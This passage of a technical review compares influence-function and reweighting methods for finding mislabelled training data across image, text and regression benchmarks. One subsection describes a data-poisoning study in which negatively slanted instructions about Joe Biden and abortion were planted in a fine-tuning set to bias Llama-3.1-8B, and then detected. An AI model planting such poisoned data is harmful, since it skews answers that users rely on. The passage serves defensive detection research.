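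Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested label flips in one direction. They took the 4s and 9s from MNIST, relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s and trained a small convolutional network. They scored each training image by its average influence on the test images that the network misclassified, using only the diagonal of the Hessian. At one threshold, the score flagged almost 90% of the flipped labels and 0.40% of the correct ones. That is roughly 1,070 wrong labels and 42 correct ones, so about 96% of the flagged images were mislabelled.

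The design probably made detection easier. Flipping only 9s pushes the network towards predicting 4, so many of the misclassified test images are likely to be 9s classified as 4s. The flipped training examples harm predictions on those images most. Jørgensen and colleagues also knew which labels they had flipped when they compared thresholds, whereas someone cleaning a real dataset would have to choose a threshold without that information.

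Influence methods with different formulas can find randomly mislabelled digits about equally well. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) mislabelled 20% of MNIST and ranked the images by self-influence. Their method, also called f-INE, records gradient dot products throughout training, both for batches that include the example and for batches that leave it out. The score measures how easily a statistical test could tell the two sets of values apart. f-INE's average recall was only 0.05% better than TracIn's, which adds up dot products over saved checkpoints. It was 3.83% better than that of ordinary influence functions and 13.85% better than that of TRAK, which compresses the gradients with a random projection and corrects them for approximate curvature.

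Panda and colleagues designed f-INE to address influence scores that vary between training runs. In one experiment, they swapped the order of two training images and changed nothing else. Each of the three older methods gave one image a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. The same label may therefore look suspicious in one run but not in the next.

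### Chest X-rays and larger image models

Detection gets harder with more complex images. Jørgensen and colleagues repeated their test on chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, where the model had to recognise fluid around the lungs. They changed 20% of the positive labels to negative and trained ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters. Flipped labels again tended to have higher harmful scores, but many correct labels scored high too.

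For one misclassified scan, three of the ten most harmful training scans had flipped labels. Jørgensen and colleagues consider this meaningful because only 20% of the training labels were flipped, but that figure is the share of positive scans whose labels were flipped. If the two classes were equally large, about 10% of all labels would be wrong, and ten random scans would include at least three mislabelled ones about 7% of the time. The example is therefore weak evidence by itself, although the scores averaged over all the misclassified scans support the same conclusion. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the network may not have learned the task well, and that computing the Hessian for only the last layer may have made the scores less reliable.

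On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Panda and colleagues again found that f-INE and TracIn performed about equally well. The average recall of f-INE was 14.04% higher than that of ordinary influence functions, a much larger gap than on MNIST, and 10.21% higher than that of TRAK.

*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) improves existing scores by changing how much each layer of the network contributes. These layer weights multiply parts of the score and, unlike example weights, do not directly affect training. The method learns them by taking the examples that currently rank highest for a query image and adjusting the layer weights to raise those examples' average score relative to the overall size of the scores. It then updates the ranking and repeats. Learning the weights requires no information about which labels are wrong and usually takes less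 than a minute.

The experiment tested the method on 50,000 ImageNet images with 10% of the labels corrupted, ranking the images by normalised self-influence. The table gives the AUC for ResNet-18 and for ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes images as a sequence of patches.

| Network | Score | Equal layer weights | Learned layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TracIn | 54.4% | 61.5% |
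| ResNet-18 | TRAK | 59.7% | 67.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | TracIn | 71.3% | 83.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | TRAK | 80.1% | 83.5% |

The learned weights helped in every case, but the choice of network mattered more. With ResNet-18, plain TracIn was barely better than a random order, and even the best score ranked a corrupted label above a correct one only about two thirds of the time. The layer weights are also learned from an existing ranking, so they inherit some of its errors, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. If rare images dominate the top of the ranking, the learned weights may favour the layers that put them there.

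Rao and colleagues report much higher numbers for SG-OIF, which updates its curvature estimates during training, but they mainly measure precision in the top 1%. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels flipped, this precision ranges from 90.9% to 91.3%, depending on how strongly the flips concentrate in a few pairs of classes. With 40% flipped, it ranges from 86.7% to 87.2%. At the lower flip rate, 91% precision in the top 1% of 50,000 images means finding about 455 of the 10,000 wrong labels.

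On CIFAR-100, SG-OIF's top-1% precision is 88.5%, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision, is only 69.8%. The ranking therefore gets considerably worse below the top 1%, which top-1% precision doesn't measure.

Several details make the SG-OIF results hard to rely on. For CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels flipped and the flips spread most widely, the main comparison gives a top-1% precision of 91.1%, but the test of individual components gives 90.2%. Some competing methods, such as Mixup, train a classifier and do not rank suspicious labels, so it is unclear what their precision figures measure. Removing any one of five components lowers the area under the precision-recall curve from 91.1% to about 60%. Such similar losses from five different changes are surprising and need independent replication.

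### Poisoned instructions for a language model

Researchers can use the same scores to search for deliberately planted training data. Panda and colleagues added 50 examples on each of two topics, Joe Biden and abortion, to LIMA, a dataset for teaching language models to follow instructions. The answers in these examples presented the topic negatively. After fine-tuning on this data, Llama-3.1-8B gave 40% more negative responses about Biden and 60% more about abortion than the same model trained on clean data.

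The search for the poisoned examples used ten two-choice questions per topic, with the negative option marked as correct. The poisoned examples lower the loss on these questions, so here the search is for the most helpful examples. f-INE placed more than 60% of the poisoned Biden instructions in the top 20% of its ranking. LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models, placed 44% there, and a random order would place 20%. Across three training runs, the average relative variation in scores was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS.

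f-INE seems to do better because it uses the whole distribution of gradient similarities, while LESS averages them over checkpoints. One poisoned answer was a story about Biden's childhood that became only mildly critical towards the end. Its average similarity to the test questions was unremarkable, but the distribution had a long tail. f-INE ranked the story in the top 10%, while LESS did not place it among the most influential examples.

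Both methods need test questions about the planted bias, so an investigator must already suspect it. Even then, checking a fifth of the dataset would miss up to 40% of the poisoned Biden instructions.

### When the model has already fitted the noise

Most of these tests look for wrong labels using a model trained on the same noisy data. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, found that this works poorly once the model has fitted the wrong labels. They trained a ResNet-34 for 100 epochs on the version of CIFAR-10N with about 40% wrong labels, where the errors come from human annotators. As training continued, the ability of LiSSA and TracIn to find wrong labels closely tracked the model's accuracy on the trusted set.

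The table gives the AUC for several methods. GEX and the repaired score both tune the trained model further on trusted examples.

| Method | AUC | AUC at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| DataInf | 55.5% | 81.4% |
| TracIn, five checkpoints | 65.7% | – |
| LiSSA | 65.8% | 79.0% |
| EK-FAC | 72.2% | 80.2% |
| GEX | 93.3% | – |
| Repaired score | 96.5% | – |

Using an earlier checkpoint can help a lot, as the theory predicts. But Ye and colleagues chose the checkpoint for LiSSA and DataInf by measuring how well it detected wrong labels, which can't be done on a dataset whose errors are unknown. An earlier checkpoint can also make detection worse. On CIFAR-100N, it lowered LiSSA's AUC from 57.5% to 54.0%.

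Ye and colleagues trace the problem to how influence formulas predict the trusted loss. An influence estimate first predicts how the parameters would move, then uses the slope of the trusted loss to predict how that movement would change the loss. If the loss curves sharply, the slope at the current parameters predicts this change poorly, even when the predicted movement is exactly right.

A flatter trusted loss should therefore help, and Ye and colleagues derive a bound that supports this. If the scores have the right sign on average for both helpful and harmful examples, the probability of a wrong sign is at most exp(−2μ²/R²), where R is the highest trusted loss within a small distance of the current parameters and μ is a lower limit on the average size of the scores. Reducing R tightens the bound, provided μ does not shrink too. The bound is about 14% if μ equals R, but if μ is a tenth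 of R, it is 98% and almost uninformative.

The usual scores shrink near a minimum of the trusted loss because the slope there is close to zero. With one parameter and a curvature of 2, moving 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01, but the change estimated from the slope at the minimum is zero. When Ye and colleagues tuned the model to a flat minimum of the trusted loss, the standard influence score had an AUC of 41.5%, worse than a random order.

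Their repair uses curvature instead of slope. They tune the noisy model on the trusted set for 1,000 steps with sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that looks for parameters around which the loss stays low. Suppose training example i then gets a small weight ε in the trusted objective. The parameters move by Δ ≈ −εH_V⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, where H_V is the Hessian of the trusted loss. At the minimum, this movement changes the trusted loss by about ½ΔᵀH_VΔ. Substituting for Δ and dropping the constant ½ε² leaves the score

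∇ℓᵢᵀ H_V⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

In practice, the method uses a diagonal approximation of H_V and treats the examples with the largest scores as mislabelled. The score has the same form as the magnitude of self-influence, but it uses a model partly corrected by tuning on the trusted data. After this tuning, a mislabelled example that the noisy model had memorised can have a large gradient again.

Switching from slope to curvature accounts for most of the improvement. When Ye and colleagues kept the old estimate of the parameter movement but used curvature to predict the loss, the AUC was 95.9%, compared with 96.5% for the full method. Flatness adds little, since ordinary tuning on the trusted set, without the sharpness-aware optimiser, also gave 95.9%.

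The repaired score uses the trusted set to train the model as well as to compute scores, so it gets more help from those examples than LiSSA does. The main experiment used 10,000 trusted images, many more than most projects could check. With 1,000, the repaired score's AUC was still 93.7%, against 64.8% for LiSSA. The main comparison does not include the plain loss of each training example under the tuned model, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the influence formula and how much from correcting the model first.

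### Signals that need no influence estimate

Wrong labels can also be found with less compute by using a model's predictions during training. Pickler and colleagues compared many such methods on images and tabular data, with both artificial and natural label noise. The most consistent method averages each class's predicted probability over all epochs and then computes a logit margin, which is the log of the highest average among the other classes minus the log of the labelled class's average. A high margin means that the model mostly gave another class a higher probability than the labelled one.

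Averaging the model's predictions over all epochs preserves evidence from before it memorises a wrong label. Suppose a cat photograph is labelled "dog". For the first 40 of 100 epochs, the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 and "dog" 0.05. It then memorises the label and gives "cat" 0.03 and "dog" 0.95. The averages are 0.378 for "cat" and 0.59 for "dog", so the margin is about −0.4. A correctly labelled cat might have averages of 0.948 for "cat" and 0.011 for the next class, and so a margin of −4.5. The margins would be much closer together in the last epoch alone. The mislabelled photograph's would be about −3.5, and that of a correct one with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.005 would be about −5.3.

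No method performed best in every setting, and performance depended on the type of noise, the number of classes, the network and the length of training. Pickler and colleagues also tried cross-validation, which scores each example with a model that was not trained on it, so the model cannot have memorised the label it is used to check. Cross-validation requires several training runs and did not consistently improve detection.

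The benchmark does not test any influence estimates, so it cannot show whether they are worth the extra resources they need. The methods it covers use predictions recorded during ordinary training, and some also use averaged model parameters. They require neither per-example gradients nor a trusted set, and the recommended one needs only a single training run. Koh and Liang found that self-influence worked better than loss, but they used the loss of a logistic regression after training, which is a weaker baseline than probabilities averaged over training.

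### Rare examples with correct labels

Self-influence and loss both tend to flag examples that are difficult for the model, whether or not their labels are wrong. In a separate experiment, Koh and Liang trained a classifier to distinguish dogs from fish and found a highly influential training image that contained both animals. The model gave the image's label a probability of 77%, and its next least confident prediction was 90%. Jørgensen and colleagues also found scans with odd patterns or artefacts among the most harmful chest X-rays.

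Flip rates of 10% or 20% can hide this problem because wrong labels greatly outnumber rare examples. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 rare but correctly labelled images that score as high as the mislabelled ones. These false alarms make up 9% of the high-scoring images if 10,000 labels are wrong, but two thirds if only 500 are. Ye and colleagues found a related effect on CIFAR-10N. Their repaired score had nearly the same AUC with 9% wrong labels as with 40%, but its average precision was 79.5% at the lower rate and 95.0% at the higher one.

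Random flips also make the two groups easier to separate, because most flips fall on ordinary images that the model would otherwise classify confidently. Human mistakes are more common on ambiguous images, which are hard for the model even when they are labelled correctly.

Validation influence can distinguish a rare but correctly labelled example from a mislabelled one, but only if the trusted set contains similar examples. The repaired score is less able to do this because it is positive for every example, whether the example would help or hurt.

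If a rare image is wrongly flagged as mislabelled, a person who checks it can confirm its label in a few seconds, but an automatic method that sets its weight to zero may remove information that no other example provides.

### From a good ranking to better training

Finding wrong labels does not guarantee a more accurate model, partly because detection metrics depend only on the order of the scores. Adding the same number to every score leaves the AUC unchanged but can change which examples clipping gives zero weight. The repaired score ranks CIFAR-10N labels very well, but clipping would remove no examples because none of the scores is negative.

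Correcting a label also does more than reducing its weight, because the example becomes useful training data instead of contributing little or, at zero weight, nothing. Koh and Liang's simulated inspector replaced each flipped label with the right one, and Pickler and colleagues likewise assume that the errors a method flags are corrected perfectly. If the scores come from a finished model, the weights can help only in a new training run, because the first model has already learned from the wrong labels.

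Detection metrics also count every false alarm equally. A method that flags 8,000 wrong labels and 2,000 correct ones gets the same score whichever correct examples it flags. Removing 2,000 near-copies of other images would barely affect accuracy, but removing every example of a rare class would leave the model unable to recognise that class.

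## Experiments on accuracy: influence weights against uniform weights

To test example weights directly, researchers flip some training labels, train one model with influence-based weights and another with uniform weights, and compare their accuracy on correctly labelled test examples. The influence-weighted model benefits from a trusted set, so a fair comparison also gives those examples to the uniformly weighted model, usually by fine-tuning it on them.

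### Random weights under uniform flips

Ren and colleagues tested their one-step algorithm this way in 2018. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform label flips and 1,000 trusted images. The table gives average test accuracy over five random splits of the data.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform weighting | 67.97% | 50.66% |
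| Uniform weighting, then fine-tuning | 78.66% | 54.52% |
| Random weights | 86.06% | 58.01% |
| Random weights, then fine-tuning | 86.55% | 58.54% |
| Influence weights | 86.92% | 61.34% |

The random weights came from a normal distribution, with negative values set to zero and the rest rescaled to sum to one. About half the examples in each batch therefore had no weight, whatever their labels. On CIFAR-10, random weights gained 18.1 points over uniform weighting and influence weights gained 19.0, so almost all of the improvement is available without information about which labels are wrong. On CIFAR-100, random weights gained 7.35 points and influence weights gained 10.68.

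Random weights can't single out wrong labels, because training used each image at least 120 times with a new weight each time, and the weights averaged out to nearly the same value for every image. They do make each update noisier. The gradient from a randomly weighted batch of 100 is about as noisy as that from an ordinary batch of 32. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser. This fits the theory, because uniform label flips shrink the expected gradient without changing its direction, so a method that only slows memorisation can still learn the true classes.

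Influence weights vary from batch to batch, and many are zero, so they probably regularise the model too. The experiment can't separate this effect from the benefit of avoiding wrong labels. Influence weights beat random weights plus fine-tuning by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and by 2.8 points on CIFAR-100, where they don't. Later studies that compare a weighting method only with uniform weighting therefore don't show whether the method found any wrong labels.

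The uniform-flip comparison also has no early-stopped model, which matters because stopping at the best epoch recovered about 30 points at the same flip rate in Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs.

### Background flips and fine-tuning

Random weights should help less when the flips are systematic, because the expected gradient then points in the wrong direction. Ren and colleagues tested this with 40% background flips, using a smaller network, ResNet-32, and ten trusted images per class.

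| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform weighting | 59.54% | 37.82% |
| Uniform weighting, early stopping | 64.96% | 39.08% |
| Random weights | 69.51% | 36.56% |
| Uniform weighting, then fine-tuning | 82.82% | 54.23% |
| Early stopping, then fine-tuning | 85.19% | 55.22% |
| Influence weights | 86.73% | 59.30% |

Influence weights now beat random weights by 17 points on CIFAR-10 and by almost 23 on CIFAR-100, but most of that lead disappears once the other models can use the trusted images. Fine-tuning the uniformly weighted network on 100 trusted images raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy by 23 points, although a network trained only on those images reached just 16%. The uniformly weighted network had evidently learned useful features despite the noise. Its main fault was probably a bias towards the background class, which a few correct labels can largely undo.

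After early stopping and fine-tuning, influence weights lead by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on CIFAR-100. Another baseline weights each class by the share of its labels that are correct, which the experimenters knew. With fine-tuning, it comes within 0.8 points of influence weights on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 without fine-tuning, its result and confidence interval are the same as those for random weights, so one of the two may be a copying error.

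### Higher flip rates, and no flips at all

The advantage of influence weights over uniform weights grows with the flip rate. In another ResNet-32 experiment, Ren and colleagues raised the flip rate from 0% to 50%. Accuracy fell by 6 points with influence weights and by more than 40 with uniform weights. The influence-weighted model also kept its accuracy to the end of training without early stopping.

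"Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning" reports that influence weights did slightly worse than uniform weighting when no labels were flipped. It attributes this to the trusted set, which is a small sample with peculiarities of its own. Shu and colleagues found a larger gap on clean labels when they compared the one-step algorithm with their own Meta-Weight-Net. The one-step algorithm's accuracy was 3 to 4 percentage points below that of uniform weighting on CIFAR-10 and 6 to 7 points below on CIFAR-100.

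With ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, the one-step algorithm was 3.6 points less accurate than uniform weighting with no labels flipped and 11.0 points more accurate with 20% flipped. If the difference changes linearly between those rates, the two methods would be equally accurate at about 5% wrong labels. The same calculation for CIFAR-100 gives about 10%. These rough estimates suggest that one-step weights could lower accuracy on a fairly clean dataset.

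### Meta-Weight-Net across flip types

Meta-Weight-Net, the small network that learns a weight for each level of training loss, largely avoids this problem. Shu and colleagues ran each test five times with 1,000 trusted images. They used a wide residual network for the uniform flips and ResNet-32 for flips to two other classes. The rows without flips come from the wide network.

| Dataset and flips | Uniform weighting | Fine-tuned | One-step weights | Meta-Weight-Net | GLC |
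|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 95.6% | 95.7% | 92.4% | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 68.1% | 80.5% | 86.9% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 53.1% | 78.8% | 82.2% | 84.1% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% to two classes | 76.8% | 82.5% | 87.9% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% to two classes | 70.8% | 74.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-100, none | 80.0% | 80.9% | 73.0% | 78.8% | 73.8% |
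| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 51.1% | 52.5% | 60.8% | 67.7% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 30.9% | 38.2% | 48.2% | 58.8% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% to two classes | 50.9% | 57.0% | 57.5% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% to two classes | 43.0% | 46.4% | 51.0% | 58.6% | 62.2% |

Meta-Weight-Net was more accurate than the one-step algorithm in every row, with the largest differences on CIFAR-100. Shu and colleagues report an accuracy gain of more than 15% at 60% uniform flips on CIFAR-100, but this is a relative gain. The lead over the next best method, GLC, is 7.9 percentage points.

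GLC corrects the loss instead of weighting examples, using the trusted set to estimate how often each true class receives each label. It did better than Meta-Weight-Net when 40% of labels flipped to two classes, probably because those flips follow the kind of fixed pattern that GLC estimates. Correcting the loss also lets a mislabelled image contribute to training, whereas a low weight mostly wastes it.

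Shu and colleagues call the two target classes similar, but they chose the classes at random. The experiment therefore doesn't test label flips between classes with similar images, the case theory predicts to be hardest.

The uniform-weighting results for these flips may also be unusually low. With 40% of CIFAR-100 labels flipped to two classes, focal loss scored 54.1%, 11 points more than uniform weighting, even though it gives more weight to examples that the model gets wrong. That should be a poor strategy when many labels are wrong. If weights that favour high-loss examples can gain 11 points, Meta-Weight-Net's gain of 15.6 can't all be credited to finding wrong labels. Shu and colleagues did not test random weights, which would have helped to show how much of the gain came from that.

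*Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) uses the same kind of test, with 1,000 trusted CIFAR images and flip rates of 20% to 60%, but changes the method. Instead of a single weight per example, a small network produces one number between 0 and 1 for each class, and training multiplies the classifier's outputs by these numbers. This can change how the model learns from a label as well as how strongly.

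In *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and colleagues analysed how the weights change during training in a variant of the one-step algorithm that updates each weight from its previous value and keeps it between 0 and 1. For very wide networks with well-separated classes, they proved that the weights of mislabelled examples fall to zero and stay there until the model fits the trusted set. After that, nothing guarantees that they remain at zero. In an experiment with two classes of MNIST digits, these weights drifted slightly above zero late in training, which can let the model memorise the wrong labels.

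Zhang and colleagues' replacement method compares the features of each training image with those of the trusted images and counts the similarity as positive if the labels agree and negative if they don't. These scores don't include the model's errors on the trusted set, so they need not shrink as those errors do. They report higher accuracy than existing weighting and selection methods on both artificial and natural noise.

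### How many trusted images are enough

Ren and colleagues varied the number of trusted images on CIFAR-10, with 40% of the labels flipped to one class. Using only 15 trusted images in total lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and using more than 100 did not improve it further. Fine-tuning did much worse with 15 images and matched their method at around 1,000. They conclude that the trusted set acts more like a regulariser than a source of training data.

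This is an easy case for a small trusted set because all the wrong labels are for the same class. A few trusted images are enough to show that the model predicts that class too often. Errors spread across many classes may require more trusted examples.

Kong, Shen and Huang (2022), in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, found that the number of trusted images mattered much more. They trained a logistic regression on two classes of MNIST digits with 40% of the labels flipped and measured the test loss, where lower is better. Uniform weighting had a loss of 0.522. Sampling training examples according to their influence lowered it to 0.493 with 100 trusted images and to 0.241 with 1,000. Changing the labels of harmful examples lowered it to 0.343 with 100 trusted images and to 0.085 with 1,000.

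With 100 trusted images, the relabelling method's loss on the trusted set was 0.068, a fifth of its test loss. Much of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to those 100 images. With 1,000 trusted images, the two losses were much closer: 0.051 on the trusted set and 0.085 on the test set. A low trusted loss is poor evidence of success when the trusted set is small, because the method relabels images to lower that loss.

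### When the trusted labels are wrong too

A trusted set may be hard to obtain, and its labels may contain errors. Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, trained Meta-Weight-Net with 1,000 reference images that had the same kind and rate of label noise as the training set. They tried two losses on these images, the usual cross-entropy and the mean absolute error, and trained the classifier with cross-entropy in both cases.

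The absolute error has a useful property under uniform flips. If the model gives class c the probability u_c, the error for label c is 2(1 − u_c). Adding this up over all K possible labels gives 2(K − 1), whatever the model predicts. Suppose that each label has a probability r of being replaced by a random class, possibly the true one. The expected loss is then

(1 − r) × (loss with the true label) + (r/K) × 2(K − 1)

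The last term is constant, so its gradient is zero. On average, the noisy reference images therefore give the same gradient as clean ones, scaled by 1 − r. Cross-entropy lacks this property because its sum over all labels is lowest when every class has the same probability, so noisy reference images shift the weights towards values that make the classifier less confident.

The accuracies largely follow this prediction.

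| Dataset and flips | Clean set, cross-entropy | Noisy set, cross-entropy | Noisy set, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 90.4% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 86.5% | 84.3% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% to two classes | 87.0% | 87.9% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 70.4% | 63.0% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 63.3% | 55.8% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% to two classes | 57.4% | 56.5% | 57.4% |

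Under uniform flips, clean reference labels gave almost no benefit when the loss was suitable. With cross-entropy, noisy reference labels lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 7 on CIFAR-100. The proof doesn't cover flips to particular classes, and the absolute error sometimes did worse on them. When 30% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped to a single other class, it reached 88.7% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for a clean reference set. Without clean labels, the approach also depends on the correct label remaining the most common one in each class.

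Ghosh and Lan also measured how well the learned weights separated correct labels from wrong ones. The results for CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels flipped to two classes are surprising.

| Reference set and loss | AUC of the weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, cross-entropy | 25.3% | 90.7% |
| Clean, cross-entropy | 94.9% | 90.3% |
| Noisy, absolute error | 96.9% | 89.8% |

An AUC of 25% means that wrong labels usually had higher weights than correct ones. The model trained with these weights was still the most accurate of the three, and almost 14 points better than the published result for uniform weighting. Ghosh and Lan point out that a model can be accurate without good detection of wrong labels. They suggest that the weights trained with absolute error rank the labels better but are too close together for the ranking to help much.

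A more basic problem is that the uniform-weighting baseline was trained differently. Ghosh and Lan copied its result from Shu and colleagues, who used an initial learning rate of 0.1, whereas Ghosh and Lan used 0.05 and trained for longer. These changes to the training procedure may therefore account for much of the gain. Training a uniformly weighted model with the new settings would have shown how much of the gain came from them.

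Researchers have since tried to do without trusted labels for language models too. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) applies the idea to data in which people choose the better of two answers. Its analysis assumes that an example's chance of entering the reference set doesn't depend on which answer is truly better. Under that assumption, the reference set and the training set have the same distribution of true preferences, even though both contain wrong labels.

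### Removing or relabelling harmful examples

Instead of lowering the weight of an example that seems mislabelled, one can remove it and retrain, or change its label. Kong and colleagues compared both methods with a third, which keeps each example with a probability based on its influence. On average, this sampling has the same effect as a fractional weight.

With two classes, influence estimates predict that relabelling a harmful example is always better than removing it. Removal takes away the example's gradient, while relabelling also adds a gradient in the opposite direction. If the model gives the current label probability p, the predicted improvement from relabelling is 1/(1 − p) times that from removal. If p is 0.1, relabelling gains only 11% more than removal, but if the model has half-learned the wrong label and p is 0.5, it gains twice as much. The calculation assumes that the changes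 are small and that examples don't affect one another, so it may fail when a method changes thousands of labels.

With more than two classes, knowing that a label is harmful isn't enough to identify the correct one. Kong and colleagues therefore replace the example's loss, −log p, with −log(1 − p). This pushes the model away from the current label without choosing another. Unlike the loss of a negatively weighted example, −log(1 − p) can't fall below zero.

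The table gives test losses for two-class MNIST at different flip rates. Relabelling applies only to examples whose estimated harm exceeds a threshold.

| Flip rate | Uniform weighting | Relabelling, high threshold | Relabelling, medium threshold | Relabelling, low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.090 |
| 20% | 0.257 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.039 |
| 50% | 0.694 | 0.090 | 0.052 | 0.041 |
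| 80% | 1.598 | 0.101 | 0.047 | 0.041 |

Relabelling worked almost as well with 80% of the labels wrong as with 20%. In a two-class problem, the two datasets contain the same amount of information, because reversing every label turns one into the other. The trusted set is needed only to determine which way round the labels are. Removal doesn't have this advantage, because discarding the 80% that are mislabelled would leave at most a fifth of the data. On three of the datasets that Kong and colleagues plotted, all with logistic regression, the test loss of removal and sampling rose with the flip rate, while that of relabelling stayed nearly flat.

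The losses also make uniform weighting look more damaging than accuracy would. At a flip rate of 20%, a model that has learned the noisy label probabilities exactly gives the true class a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.223. Such a model would still classify almost every digit correctly, even though the measured loss, 0.257, is about ten times the loss without noise. The predicted loss is 0.693 at 50%, the same as guessing, and 1.609 at 80%, both very close to the measured values. For a simple model at low flip rates, much of the improvement in test loss is therefore probably due to higher confidence rather than higher accuracy.

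Relabelling is riskier than down-weighting if the scores are wrong. When no labels had been flipped, relabelling with the low threshold changed 530 of the 11,684 labels and more than tripled the test loss. On noisy CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, relabelling lowered the test loss, but its performance still worsened as the noise increased, which Kong and colleagues attribute to inaccurate influence estimates. With correct CIFAR-10 labels, removal and sampling were slightly worse than uniform weighting for this network, while relabelling lowered the test loss from 0.774 to 0.605.

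### Noisy language tasks

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested removal on more recent language models. They used eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. For each task, they took up to 4,500 training examples, flipped 20% of the labels and fine-tuned a model. They then scored every example, removed the lowest-ranked 30% and fine-tuned the model again from the start. They repeated the procedure with ten random seeds.

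Of 4,500 examples, 900 have wrong labels, and the method removes 1,350. A perfect ranking would remove all 900 mislabelled examples and leave 3,150 with correct labels. Random removal would leave about 630 wrong labels among the 3,150, which keeps the share of wrong labels at 20%, so it amounts to uniform weighting on a smaller dataset.

Vitel and Chhabra report win rates, the share of paired comparisons in which one setting gave higher accuracy than the others. On Llama-3.2 1B, no influence setting did better than random removal, which had a win rate of 64%. The best setting, which used DataInf scores from the fifth to eighth attention layers, had the same rate. The scores identified many wrong labels, but other mislabelled examples were ranked among the most helpful.

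Other models gave better results. On Mistral 7B, DataInf scores from early and middle attention layers had win rates of about 70%, and accuracy was 10% to 15% higher with the best layers than with the worst. The classification head, which outputs the class, was generally the least useful layer. On the smaller RoBERTa-Large, the last attention layers worked best with DataInf. Someone who used the same layers for every model could therefore conclude either that influence-based removal works well or that it fails.

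Averaging, the usual way to combine influence scores, can let a few very large values determine the ranking. Vitel and Chhabra instead use voting. For each validation example in each layer, they assign votes against the training examples with the lowest scores, with the most votes going to the lowest. On Mistral, voting raised DataInf's win rate in the first eight layers to 84%. It also strengthened the link between removing more wrong labels and higher accuracy. For DataInf, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.5 to 0.9 on Mistral but stayed at 0.6 on Llama.

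Win rates count a gain of 0.1 points the same as a gain of 10, so these results show little about how much influence scores improve accuracy in absolute terms. Vitel and Chhabra also recorded each run's best test accuracy over all epochs, which makes every setting look somewhat better than it would in use.

### A regression case with noisy costs

In *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, Zhang and colleagues tested their weights on labels that are numbers instead of classes. Their models predict costs, such as travel times, for an optimisation program. The researchers added random errors to 20% or 30% of the training labels and measured regret, the extra cost of the chosen decision compared with the best one.

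| Training method | Random problems | Shortest path | Shortest path, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform weighting | 0.356 | 1.003 | 1.432 |
| Trusted set only | 0.418 | 0.999 | 1.421 |
| Influence weights, five rounds | 0.345 | 0.944 | 1.451 |
| Influence weights, one round, linear rule | 0.353 | 0.983 | 1.396 |
| Uniform weighting, clean labels | 0.279 | 0.851 | 1.345 |

With a linear model, five rounds of exponential weighting removed 39% of the regret caused by the noise on the shortest-path problem, but only about 15% on the random problems. The errors averaged zero, so they made the fitted model less precise without pushing it in a consistent direction. Uniform weighting works fairly well with such noise, as it does with uniform label flips early in training.

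The repeated method did worse than uniform weighting when the model was a neural network. A single round that adds a multiple of the score to each weight did better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that influence estimates are less accurate for nonlinear models and that the errors build up over rounds. But when they kept the linear model and made the true costs nonlinear, the repeated method still had the lowest regret of any method trained on noisy data. The problem therefore seems to come from scoring a nonlinear model rather than from a linear model's imperfect fit to the data.

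They also varied the trusted set from 5 to 150 examples, alongside 500 noisy ones. Uniform weighting was best with very few trusted examples, because the influence scores were unreliable, and training on the trusted set alone was best with many. Influence weights were best only in between. A theorem for linear models predicts the same order, although it compares only upper bounds on the regret. For image classifiers, influence weights probably remain best up to much larger trusted sets, because a network trained only on 1,000 trusted CIFAR-10 images reached just 47% accuracy in experiments by Ren and colleagues.

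### Gains over uniform weighting and over simple baselines

The final table compares the gains. A simple baseline here is a method that trains one model without influence estimates, learned weights or knowledge of the noise. These baselines include random weights, early stopping, fine-tuning, self-paced learning, Reed's method and D2L. Self-paced learning leaves out high-loss examples at first, Reed's method mixes each label with the model's own prediction, and D2L uses a measure of dimensionality to detect when overfitting begins. The simple baseline is random removal for the noisy language tasks and training on the trusted set alone for regression.

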